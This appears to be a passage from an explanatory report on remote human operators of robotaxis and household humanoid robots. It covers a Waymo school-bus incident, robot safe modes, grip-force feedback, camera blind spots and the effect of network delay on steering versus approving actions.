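The companies all said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. The senator's office asks whether a network delay had given the operator an outdated picture, but offers no evidence that one did. Whatever the cause, the car's own checks did not catch the operator's misunderstanding of the scene.

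### How robots differ from cars

A robotaxi can usually pull over and wait if its operator is slow or the connection fails. Some robots can't stop as simply. A humanoid has to keep its balance even when standing still, and NEO nearly fell over closing a dishwasher in an early press trial while a person was guiding its movements. Mavridou and colleagues describe a failing robot that enters a safe mode, alerts a person, or both, but for a humanoid on a staircase, someone would first have to work out what the safe mode is.

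Another difference is that a household robot has to touch objects to do its job, while a car should touch nothing but the road. A remote operator can see a robot's hand close around a wine glass, but she can't see how hard it is squeezing. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control. To use that information, the operator would need to see the grip force on her screen, preferably next to the hand.

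Cameras limit the operator's view with both kinds of machine, but a robot's own arm or load can easily block the view of its work. NEO's operator sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head. 1X promises to blur people in the video and to let owners mark rooms as off-limits. This protects the household but may make it harder to judge whether someone is about to reach into the robot's way. In Ruan and colleagues' experiment, the laser sensor had blind spots where the autonomy could fail. An operator who sees only what the robot's sensors detect has the same blind spots, so a separate camera on the wall might help her more than a longer explanation from the robot.

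Network delay matters most when a person steers by hand. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its US centers and 250 to its centers abroad, and the senator's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established a limit for giving advice. Suppose an operator steers an arm moving at half a meter per second, with a delay of 250 milliseconds each way. After the camera captures an obstacle, the arm travels 25 centimeters before her correction arrives, even if she reacts instantly. If she only has to approve "Lower to shelf", the same half second is a small part of her 18 seconds and matters little unless someone moves something onto the shelf in the meantime.
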